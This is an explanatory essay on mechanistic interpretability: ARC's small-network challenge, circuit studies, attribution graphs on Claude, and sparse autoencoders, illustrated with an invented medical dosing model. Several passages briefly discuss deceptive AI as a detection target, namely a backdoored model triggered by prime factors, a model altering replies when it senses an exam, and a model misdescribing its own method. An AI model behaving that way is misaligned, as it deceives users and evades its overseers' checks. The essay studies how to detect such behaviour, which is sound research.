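People can use this argument to learn things about the network that would be difficult or impossible to learn from a record of correct answers. ARC estimates that a tester would need tens of thousands of trials to measure the error rate as precisely. The argument also shows that all the errors involve pairs of nearly equal numbers. Someone who only compared numbers that differ by at least 1% could therefore rely on every answer, even if the numbers came from a source nobody had tested.

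### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC's next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through its wedges one by one is already a poor explanation. The number of wedges grows exponentially with depth, and in much deeper networks the checks would take far more bits than the weights contain. The researchers reduced the number of separate checks by finding approximate symmetries in the weights. They believe they "more-or-less" understand this network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

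Researchers have not fully reverse engineered a 16-neuron network that finds the second largest of ten numbers. The network has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. They did work out that two of its neurons together track the largest number so far, and a third holds the gap between that number and the latest one. Two others hold a similar gap, but measured from what the largest number would be if one particular position were left out. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the second largest becomes the largest. The researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy.

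However, the researchers could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to any of the 22 in the hand-built network. Eleven of the 16 remain unexplained, and most of these have too many strong connections to analyze in the same way. The explanations of the other five are approximations, and nobody has added up their errors. So the researchers know a good method for the task and can see that the network uses something like it in places, but they can't derive the 95.3% figure from the weights.

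ARC issued a challenge to do so, or at least to estimate the accuracy as closely as random testing could with the same amount of computation. Readers of the post soon contributed partial analyses. Martin Keane found that when the largest number comes before the second largest, a different pattern of neurons drops to zero for each distance between them, but he said there was more to the network than he understood. Some months later Hilton called the progress on these models "fairly marginal" and did not think anyone was much closer to meeting the challenge.

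In a related and more active contest, ARC offered prizes for estimating the average outputs of networks with random weights and 32 hidden layers. The first phase closed in August 2026. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) summarises the published entries, but it was produced with a language model's help, so its details need some caution. According to this summary, methods that run the network on carefully chosen inputs did better than methods that calculate from the weights. The best new weight-based method had about eight times the squared error of a good sampling method on the same networks. Final results on unseen networks were still to come. For now, testing a network seems to be a better way to find out how it performs than deducing this from its weights, unless the network is tiny.

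A language model with a billion parameters has more than two million times as many as the network that ARC failed to explain. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most research on larger models hasn't aimed for ARC's standard. Researchers have usually tried to explain one behaviour at a time, and they have made more progress on that.

### Circuits in larger models

The modular-addition network is probably the best-known success. It is a transformer with one layer, which Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023, and it adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It treats each number as an angle. On an ordinary clock, nine o'clock is at 270° and five hours are 150°, which gives 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and 60° is two o'clock. The network represents angles by their sines and cosines and adds them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

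cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The network then scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the difference between the angle for *a* + *b* and the angle for *c*. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the difference is zero, so the correct answer scores highest. With 113 hours on the clock, a neighbouring wrong answer would score about 0.998, almost as high. The network therefore repeats this at several frequencies, with hands that go round the clock at different speeds, and adds up the scores. The scores all peak at the right answer and mostly differ elsewhere. ARC lists modular addition among the earlier attempts at full understanding, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks in ARC's stricter sense.

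In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained a behaviour of GPT-2, an early language model that nobody had designed for such study. After a text such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", the model predicts "Anna", which researchers call indirect-object identification. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Roughly, some heads detect that Tom appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the last ones copy the remaining name. Gao notes that this circuit contains more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels for one simple behaviour. It leaves out the layers between the attention layers. Wang's team also found heads that made the right answer less likely, and spare heads that took over when the team switched off the usual ones.

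Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid such tangles by training easier-to-read models. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron has few connections and can't easily spread one concept over many places. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every activation outside it at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on its task collapsed.

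One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, channels, and places where a component reads or writes) connected by 9 edges, which are nonzero weights. An early layer contains one neuron that is active for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

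Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then compares the average with a threshold. They predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model would close only one. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers knew which new inputs would cause trouble before trying them, which is the kind of knowledge the clinic lacked when it opened its ward for premature babies.

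Gao and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of these results. They interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its four main components have to the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably do something else, which the explanation doesn't cover. The models are also new ones that the researchers built to be readable. They are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. The researchers also haven't managed to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two, in the hope of explaining models that people already use, but the results are preliminary.

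Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a weight-sparse transformer one can explain without first choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then examined these places and proposed a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "just after a quotation mark". They tested the rule on new text. If it is correct, zeroing the weight only where the rule applies should harm the predictions nearly as much as zeroing it everywhere, and zeroing it everywhere else should do little harm.

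In the model from Gao and colleagues, about 35% of the sampled nonzero weights passed this test on one new stretch of text, and 15% passed reliably across ten stretches. In an ordinary small language model, only 0.4% passed reliably. Sparse training helps, but even in a model built for readability, most of the sampled nonzero weights had no short description that passed reliably. Such a description also covers only *when* a weight matters, so someone could have one for every weight and still not know what the weights compute together.

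### Whether anyone could hold all the detail

One person who replied to Gao's post questions whether the goal makes sense. They consider full understanding unattainable if it means that a particular person can answer any question about a model without delegating to another system, because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and nobody can keep it all in mind. The clinic's model alone would contain thousands of drug names with their doses and common misspellings.

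The writer thinks that requiring only the ability to answer any one question, given plenty of time, also fails, because a person can't be certain of the answer without showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether its model ever gives a baby an adult's dose. Researchers who have traced the dosing circuit can show that it never does this, but some other part of the network might override the circuit when a request arrives in Portuguese. To rule this out, they would have to examine the rest of the network too.

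Defenders could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from cruder methods, though not certain. The writer used to be more hopeful about this, but notes that backup heads take over from others and that some heads work against the right answer. Both make it hard in practice to say what any one part contributes. The writer also doesn't see why defenders call this goal ambitious if it is all they want.

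This objection fits the record well. ARC could rule out hidden structure in the ten-parameter model because its argument covered every wedge. Its attempt on the 432-parameter model failed largely because eleven neurons remained unexplained and could have been doing anything. The objection is decisive against claims of certainty about a large model, but it has less force against the modest claim that explaining more of a network leaves less room for hidden structure. The writer also supports most of the research that Gao recommends.

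*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell. But this only makes the detail accessible and doesn't reduce how much of it there is.

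A better reply is that the detail may be organised into recurring patterns. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, describes some patterns that recur within a network and others that recur across networks. If a few patterns accounted for most of a model, people could learn those and look up the rest, much as chemists don't memorise every compound. Gao hopes that studying small models closely will reveal such patterns. However, most known examples come from models that process images, because superposition has made similar structure harder to find in language models.

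ARC wants an algorithm that takes in a network's weights and computes whatever quantity people are interested in, such as the probability of a rare failure, so that no person has to hold the detail in memory. ARC calls this aim ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. People would then be relying on the algorithm, but that could still be an improvement, since they can study a fixed procedure and test it on small networks where they know the answer. No such algorithm exists yet, even for the network with 432 parameters.

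### What a full account would justify

If researchers nevertheless succeeded with the clinic's model, they could calculate how often its answers are wrong on inputs like those tested, as ARC did for its smallest network. The pharmacists' 3,000 prescriptions already provide good evidence of that error rate for much less work, so a full account would add little except about rare errors like the tenfold overdose.

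Full reverse engineering would add much more on new kinds of input. The researchers would know what the model does for a baby of 0.9 kilograms before anyone used it on the ward. This would hold only for the version they had analysed, because further training changes the weights.

A full account would also be the strongest possible evidence that the model is not misleading its users. Researchers who had accounted for every weight would find the part of the network that checks for the prime factors that set off Hubinger's imagined model, without needing the factors themselves. They could also compare the model's explanation of its answer with the calculation that produced the answer.

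Even so, the nurse could not be sure that this answer is correct. The researchers could show her that the model multiplied 18 by 15 and which weights store the 15, but the model learned that number from text. If the text was out of date and later trials have shown that the drug is safe only at 10 milligrams per kilogram, the right dose is 180 milligrams. The model would still return 270, with every part of its mechanism working as the researchers described. It reports the dose it learned, so it isn't misleading anyone, but its weights may not distinguish a correct dose from a mistaken one that was common in the training data.

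In modular addition and AlgZoo, the task itself determines the right answer, so this problem doesn't arise. In medicine, researchers need a source of right answers before they can calculate an error rate. If they used the same outdated handbook, they would find the model almost perfectly accurate.

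## Knowing the algorithm but not every detail of its implementation

On a middle view of trust in language models, people should know how a model represents a problem and what steps it takes before they rely on it, but they don't need to know what every weight contributes. Similarly, a mechanical cash register and an electronic one can add up a bill by the same steps, though one uses cogs and the other uses microchips. Someone who knows the steps can work out what either machine will do with a new bill without knowing how its parts work.

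David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, separated these kinds of knowledge into three levels. At the computational level, someone knows what a system computes and why that suits its purpose. A cash register adds, which suits a shop because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. At the algorithmic level, they know how the system represents its inputs and what steps it follows. The register may store prices in decimal and add them column by column from the right, carrying whenever a column passes nine, or it may store them in binary. At the implementation level, they know how the cogs or transistors carry out those steps.

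The clinic's two invented models do the same job, but they differ at the algorithmic level because one multiplies and the other looks up a stored dose. That difference mattered for the 0.9-kilogram baby. Two models that both multiply could have entirely different weights, but this wouldn't matter to the clinic as long as both multiplied accurately.

### Levels and kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) proposes a different division, into three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and input data used. Creel likens functional transparency to Marr's algorithmic level and run transparency to his hardware level,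 but doesn't match structural transparency to a level. For neural networks, structural transparency is closest to knowing what most people now call the implementation, because they use that word for the weights and neurons and seldom for the chips.

| What someone knows about the clinic's model | Marr's level | Creel's term |
|---|---|---|
| That it should return the right dose for the patient | Computational | None |
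| That it multiplies the weight by the dose per kilogram | Algorithmic | Functional transparency |
| How its weights and neurons carry out the multiplication | Implementation, in the usual sense for neural networks | Structural transparency |
| What happened when this nurse typed this request | Implementation, in Marr's sense of hardware (input data included) | Run transparency |

Creel argues that people can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the others. Programmers usually know the algorithm before they write the code. With a neural network, the code comes first, and people who can read every weight may still lack functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm.

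Knowing the algorithm is also no substitute for knowing about the particular run. Suppose the nurse enters the child's weight in pounds, as 40, and the model treats the figure as kilograms. It multiplies 40 by 15 and returns 600 milligrams, following its algorithm correctly. Creel's own example is the scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the scores rely on the number of past arrests, and police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the data will bias the scores, and nobody would find that bias by reading the algorithm or the code.

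### The case for functional organisation

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires knowing a system's functional organisation, meaning which parts do which jobs and how they work together. They mainly argue against explaining AI systems one decision at a time. LIME, a popular tool, does this by fitting a simple formula to a program's answers around a single case and listing the factors that mattered most, such as sneezing and headache for a diagnosis of flu. Creel considers this a limited kind of functional transparency, but notes that the program itself never uses the formula. Kästner and Crook object that such lists don't let anyone predict what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation.

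Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook think ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. But researchers who studied the network found neurons that respond both to images and to text. Anyone who knows about those neurons can expect written labels to cause errors in other pictures too, which would matter if a similar model were scanning luggage for weapons.

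A single photograph of a labelled apple would also have revealed the fault, without anyone looking inside the model. But a tester has to think of labelling an apple, and knowing about the neurons gives her a reason to try it.

Kästner and Crook also describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Early neurons respond to simple edge patterns, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. The neurons might instead have recognised a fixed set of curved objects, much as the clinic's second model has stored doses for common weights. To rule this out, the researchers showed the network artificial curves and found that neither colour nor fill made a difference.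 They then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow the algorithm they had described, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Some critics think that a model like GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, is too complex for anyone to explain. In reply, Kästner and Crook also say that networks contain recurring patterns and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. They offer no general rule for how much is enough, because people want different things from AI systems. But Kästner and Crook do want an account of how the whole system works, which is much more than the algorithm for one task. Curve detection, for example, is a small part of what InceptionV1 does.

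### Testing a proposed algorithm

An algorithm can give the same answers as a model without being the one the model uses. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, is a way to test whether the model uses a given algorithm. A researcher writes a high-level algorithm whose steps have named variables, and maps each variable to particular activations in the network. She then tests the map with interchange interventions, in which she runs the network on one input but replaces the activations for one variable with those she recorded on another input. If the map is right, the network's output should match what the algorithm gives after the same replacement.

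Suppose a small network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher thinks that it first computes an intermediate variable *s* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and that one direction in a middle layer carries *s*.

1. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3. According to the algorithm, *s* is 3, and the output is 6.
2. She runs it on 4, 5 and 6, where *s* is 9 and the output is 15, and records the network's activation along that direction.
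3. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but with the recorded activation in place of the original one.
4. She works out what the algorithm gives if *s* is 9 and *c* is still 3, which is 12, and compares this with the network's output.

If the network returns 12, the swap counts as an agreement. If it returns 6, that direction probably has no effect on the answer, and if it returns 15, the direction probably carries the total of all three numbers. She repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The agreement rate is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's, so 940 matches in 1,000 swaps would be 94%. She should leave out pairs with the same value of *s*, because those swaps shouldn't change the answer and would inflate the rate.

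A network that computes *a* + (*b* + *c*) would pass every ordinary test that this one passes, but it never computes *a* + *b*, so the researcher shouldn't find a direction that carries that sum. She has to choose the activations carefully, because copying everything the network stores about *a* and *b* would give 12 even if the network hadn't yet added them. More than one algorithm may pass this test, so a high success rate doesn't single out one explanation.

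In the clinic, copying the activations for 36 kilograms into the run for the 18-kilogram child is an interchange intervention, and an output of 540 counts as an agreement. But a model that had stored the dose for 36 kilograms would also return 540. The researcher learns more by replacing an intermediate result. The model may multiply 18 by 15 by adding 10 × 18 = 180 and 5 × 18 = 90. She can copy the first product from the run for a 20-kilogram child, where it is 200. The algorithm then gives 200 + 90 = 290, which is the wrong dose for both children, so a model that looked up finished doses would not be expected to return it.

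Some philosophers set a similar condition for saying that a network represents anything at all. Beckmann and Queloz cite Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026), who argue that an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and the network uses it in a way that explains the network's success. An activation that merely rises and falls with the patient's weight would not meet this condition.

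### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Causal abstraction requires a guess about the algorithm, and for large language models researchers often don't have one. Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to supply such guesses. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method and used it to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then on sale.

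The researchers first built a "replacement model", in which 30 million features replace the neurons in the layers between the attention layers. They trained these features to reproduce what those layers compute. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the real model and added "error nodes" to make up for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then traced how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, and deleted the features that contributed little. In the resulting diagram, arrows connect the words of the prompt to the output through a series of features. The researchers simplified the diagram further by grouping features with related meanings by hand.

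Such a graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the real model and test it there. In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while also using a more direct route to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention in which the variable is the US state.

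For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths running side by side. One dealt with rough size. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt with the last digit. It had a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and this fed into a feature for sums that end in 5. The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is nearer. (Beckmann and Queloz mention another signal, for the last two digits, so even this account is simplified.)

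When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately during training. A language model's account of its own algorithm is therefore poor evidence of how it works, even when the answer is right and the model has no incentive to hide anything.

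Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. The examples they published are successes, and they believe that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So their method would probably not show how the model reached a particular answer. The rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for single weights in 2026 don't show this either.

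### Whether the algorithm carries over

People who know a model's algorithm can predict its answers to new inputs, provided that it uses the same algorithm there. The addition study contains some evidence of such reuse. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The 6 plus 9 feature also helped the model fill in a table of astronomical observations.

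In those cases the model had to recognise that it should add something, and what to add, before the addition mechanism could help. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does this. This gap is serious for the clinic, because a researcher might understand the multiplication perfectly and still not know which requests trigger it.

A network's method can also change during training. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the modular-addition network began by memorising its training examples and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers tested memorisation and the general method separately by switching off the other at various points in training. The network went from being like the clinic's second model to being like its first. Anyone could have noticed the change without looking inside the network, because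 a clock with 113 hours allows only 12,769 sums and a computer can try them all. Nobody can try every request that a language model might receive, so knowing which method it is using would help much more.

Fully trained models may also switch methods. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. It represents the state of the board in its activations, and when researchers altered the representation of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Towards the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this representation. Neel Nanda and colleagues suspected that it switched to simpler rules of thumb once few squares were left. A researcher who tested only the opening moves would have identified the right algorithm for that stage, but the model might not use it at the end of the game.

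A language model often runs several methods at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content could overwhelm it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that finding a sound circuit doesn't justify the trust we would place in a mind that relied on a few general principles.

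That warning seems right, but it is more a reason to test a circuit before trusting it than an objection to the standard itself. If cruder mechanisms override a sound circuit, that circuit isn't the algorithm behind the answer. A good set of interchange interventions would show this, because the agreement rate would drop on the inputs where the other mechanisms determine the output. As with causal scrubbing, the difficulty is that researchers have to include such inputs.

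A model may follow the right algorithm inexactly. Creel describes how scientists used two cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB, to implement the same mathematical model. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about, and they had to check details such as how accurately the programs computed integrals. These scientists knew the algorithm and could read the code. Researchers know much less about how closely a language model's weights follow an algorithm's steps, and they don't know this even for ARC's 432-parameter network.

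The two paths for 36 + 59 show how an approximate step could matter. If the model combines them as simply as it appears to in the graph, and the rough estimate is off by slightly more than five, the last digit will still be right but the answer will be wrong by ten. Suppose the clinic's model worked out doses in a similar way. An extra 10 milligrams would make little difference to the child who should get 270, but a baby who should get 13.5 would get 23.5, almost three quarters too much. Someone who knew only that the model multiplies would not expect this error. To anticipate it, they would have to learn some of the implementation, including how precise each step is over the range of weights on the ward.

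### What the clinic could rely on

Suppose researchers have identified the multiplication algorithm in the clinic's model, and it agrees with the model in all of 3,000 interchange interventions. By the same arithmetic as for the pharmacists' test, the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement is 0.1% for prescriptions like those in the sample. This adds a little to the evidence that the model's answers are reliable on such prescriptions. The pharmacists' record is more direct evidence, because they compared the model's doses with their own, while the researchers compared the model with an algorithm that might be wrong.

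The researchers' work is much more useful for new kinds of input. They can make up thousands of babies of different weights, run the swaps on those and see whether the model still multiplies, all without knowing the right dose for any of them. A pharmacist can then judge whether plain multiplication suits newborns, which takes far less time than judging thousands of separate doses. If it doesn't, the clinic learns this before a baby gets the wrong dose. If it does, and the steps are precise enough at low weights, the clinic has good reason to expect reliable answers on the ward. That reason holds only where the researchers have shown that the same algorithm runs. This may be enough for a dosing program, but a general assistant does many different tasks, and knowing its algorithm for one of them doesn't show how it does the rest.

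Whether this answer is correct depends on what the model did this time, so the nurse would need to know that it multiplied and that it started from the right weight and the right dose per kilogram. An attribution graph might show some of this, but usually wouldn't. In one medical case that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about her vision. The graph showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fitted a different diagnosis it had also represented. In another case, about a man who was short of breath, they could not clearly trace why the model had considered a heart condition that shaped its answer. They warn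 against treating such results as grounds to trust medical answers without an expert. A nurse could also check the dose in a handbook faster than anyone could trace the model's computation.

Knowing the algorithm would also help researchers detect when the model misleads users about how it reached an answer. If it claimed to have multiplied but had looked the dose up, they could tell, as Anthropic's researchers could with 36 + 59. But they would know only how the model works out doses. If another part of the network changed the reply whenever a request looked like an exam, they could describe the multiplication perfectly and still miss that change.

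## A complete list of the features a model represents

A complete list of the features in the clinic's model would cover the whole model, not just the dosing. An auditor could check the list to see whether the model represents "this is probably an exam".

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the hope that a complete list of a model's features could give grounds for saying that the model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Someone with such a list could make claims about all the features at once, and might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. This idea is now called enumerative safety.

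They noticed a problem with its simplest form. A model that knows a lot about the world has to represent unpleasant things in it, so an auditor should expect to find a feature for deception even in an honest model. They suggested a subtler claim, that the features for deception play no part in certain circuits. An auditor could also check that those features are inactive while the model answers a particular request. Either way, the argument relies on four premises:

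1. Features are the right units, so that whatever the model does, it does by combining them.
2. The list is complete.
3. Each label says correctly what its feature represents.
4. The model can't do harm of the relevant kind without using a feature that people would recognise as dangerous.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in tiny networks whose features they had chosen themselves. In one experiment a network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. In a real language model nobody knows the features beforehand, so researchers have to recover them from the activations. They mostly use sparse autoencoders, which work like this:

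1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. An encoder computes a number for each item in a long list, called the dictionary. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The resulting numbers are the code, and most of them should be zero.
3. A decoder holds one direction for each item. It multiplies each direction by the item's number in the code and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the original activations.
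4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible.

If *a*ᵢ are the activations, *â*ᵢ the reconstructed ones and *f*ⱼ the numbers in the code, a common form of the loss is

*L* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *â*ᵢ)² + λ Σ*f*ⱼ.

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total of the code, and λ determines how much it counts. (Some newer versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of items to be active.)

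Imagine a layer of the clinic's model with two neurons. One is active when the patient is a child and the other when the drug is an antibiotic. The dictionary has three items, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A nurse asks about an antibiotic for a child, and the activations are 3.2 and 3.85. The encoder computes:

| Item | Weighted sum | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 − 2 × 3.85 = −4.5 | 0 |
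| 2 | 3.85 − 2 × 3.2 = −2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 × 3.2 + 2 × 3.85 − 9.1 = 5 | 5 |

The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and gets (3, 4). This misses the true activations by 0.2 and 0.15, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5625.

The autoencoder could have described these activations with zero error by using items 1 and 2, at strengths 3.2 and 3.85, but the penalty would have been 0.705, so training favours the single item. A researcher who looked at the texts where item 3 is active would label it "child who needs an antibiotic". The label would be accurate, but the network represents the two facts separately.

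### What a dictionary of 34 million features left out

The best-known attempt at a very long list is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so the working list was closer to 12 million. The model could name every London borough when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

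Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it came up in the text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. Language models know about many rare things. Elhage and colleagues remark that models had heard of several people in their own group, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million. A rarely prescribed drug may be just as obscure, and an unusual sign that a request is a test could be rarer still.

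The reconstructions were also incomplete. They used fewer than 300 items per token on average and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some of the rest may be noise, but running a model on such reconstructions makes its predictions worse, so the model uses some of what they leave out.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the list was complete. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, points out in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that a large enough dictionary could have one item for each piece of text it was trained on. It would then reconstruct its training data perfectly without explaining anything. Nobody knows how many features the model has, so the list can't be checked against a known total. When Templeton (2026) and 25 co-authors reposted the paper in May 2026, they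 still wrote in the abstract that the set of features was incomplete. They also acknowledged there that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model computes.

### Whether the items are the right units

In the invented example, the dictionary combined two things that the network kept apart. Smith describes the same risk with coloured shapes. If a model has three features for colours and three for shapes, six items can describe every coloured shape. A larger dictionary may instead learn nine items, one for each combination, and so seem to have found more features. Bart Bussmann and colleagues found something like this in 2024 when they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as science, Germany and famous people.

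Larger dictionaries also tend to split general items into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Where a small dictionary has an item for dogs, a larger one may have items for greyhounds and poodles. Splitting may only add detail, but in 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found a more troubling form, called feature absorption. They looked for items that track the first letter of a word, since these are easy to check. One item seemed to be active for words beginning with S, but it was inactive on "short", which had its own item that had absorbed the first-letter information. The same thing happens in the invented dictionary. Item 1 looks like a reliable sign that the patient is a child, but it is at zero when the child needs an antibiotic. Someone who used it to check whether the model represented the patient as a child would get the wrong answer for those patients.

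If a model had one true list of features, two attempts to find it should give roughly the same result. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, using the same text and changing only the random numbers from which training starts. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. The other 70% may still be meaningful, since several different lists could each describe the model accurately. But it is hard to see how an auditor could rule out a feature because one run didn't produce it, when another run might have.

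Another objection is that researchers should study the procedures that produce activations rather than the activations themselves. A single general procedure can produce thousands of different activation patterns, and an autoencoder trained only on the patterns may list each of them as a basic unit. In the modular-addition network, a dictionary might contain 113 items, one for each number from 0 to 112, without showing that the network represents the numbers as angles and adds them all in the same way. The general procedures are also likely to matter more for safety, because they let a model handle inputs that weren't in its training data.

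In 2025 Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team tested dictionaries on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' requests. They compared the dictionaries with a linear probe, a single direction fitted to the model's ordinary activations using labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests missing from its examples. No single dictionary item could recognise harmful intent, even in the training examples. A combination of about 20 items could, and it also worked on similar requests, but it did clearly worse on new kinds. So did a probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. The team then gave this line of research a lower priority. In the same year Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, under difficult conditions such as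 few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for the dictionaries.

These results are for detecting something the researchers had already named and could collect examples of. A dictionary is supposed to help most when nobody knows what to look for, and a probe can't help then. But enumerative safety needs the list to work on new kinds of input, and the dictionaries did worst on those.

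### Whether the labels are right

People usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, which are a small and unrepresentative sample. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature because, although its strongest activations concern the bridge, most of its activations occur on unrelated text. If the clinic had a feature labelled "overdose", its highest values might all come from overdoses while many lower values came from ordinary warnings on packaging. An auditor who treated any activity as a danger sign would get constant false alarms, and one who looked only at high values could miss real cases. Even convincing labels aren't much reassurance, since researchers have found features that look meaningful in autoencoders trained on random networks.

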